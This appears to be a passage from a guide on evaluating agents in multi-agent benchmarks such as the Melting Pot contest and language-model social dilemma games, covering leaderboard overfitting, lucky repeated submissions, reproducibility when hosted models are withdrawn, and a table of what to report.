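Leaderboard scores reveal information about hidden opponents, so entrants who adjust their agents after each score can fit them to opponents they have never seen. Submitting the same agent repeatedly also makes its best score too high by luck. With 60 independent attempts, the best score will be about 2.3 standard errors too high on average, which is 4.6 points if the standard error is 2. In the development phase of the Melting Pot contest, each participant could submit twice a day. Scoring the chosen agent once more, on new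 matches against new opponents, removes both advantages.

Hosted models also make results harder to reproduce, because a provider can withdraw a model that served as an opponent. If one of Tewolde and colleagues' six models were withdrawn, 6 of the 21 line-ups in the prisoner's dilemma and 21 of the 56 in the public goods game could not be rerun. Replacing it with a newer model would change every other model's average.

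Researchers can recalculate old scores from saved transcripts, but testing a new agent requires opponents that can still be run. Opponents with downloadable weights stay usable longer, as do strategies that a language model has written out as code. Zúñiga Bolívar permanently archived the simulation code along with the exact model versions.

### What to report

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
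| Each opponent's code, weights or exact model version | The score is relative to these opponents |
| How the evaluator chose the opponents and scenarios | A selection can favour one agent |
| Separate counts of opponents, scenarios and episodes | Thousands of episodes may involve only four opponents |
| What the error bar covers | It may allow only for luck in the same matches |
| Results for each opponent and scenario, including the worst | Averages and interquartile means can hide failures |
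| Full prompts and action labels, with results for several wordings | Wording can move cooperation by tens of percentage points |
| Temperature, reasoning settings, seeds and dates of runs | Settings change behaviour, and hosted models may change over time |
| Match schedule, seats and speaking order | Agents may have had easier opponents or better positions |
| Number of invalid answers and the rule for them | The rule alone can change the cooperation rate |
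| Number of earlier submissions and the feedback entrants received | The best of many attempts is partly luck |
| Raw match records and which opponents are still available | Others can check the scores even if they can't rerun the matches |
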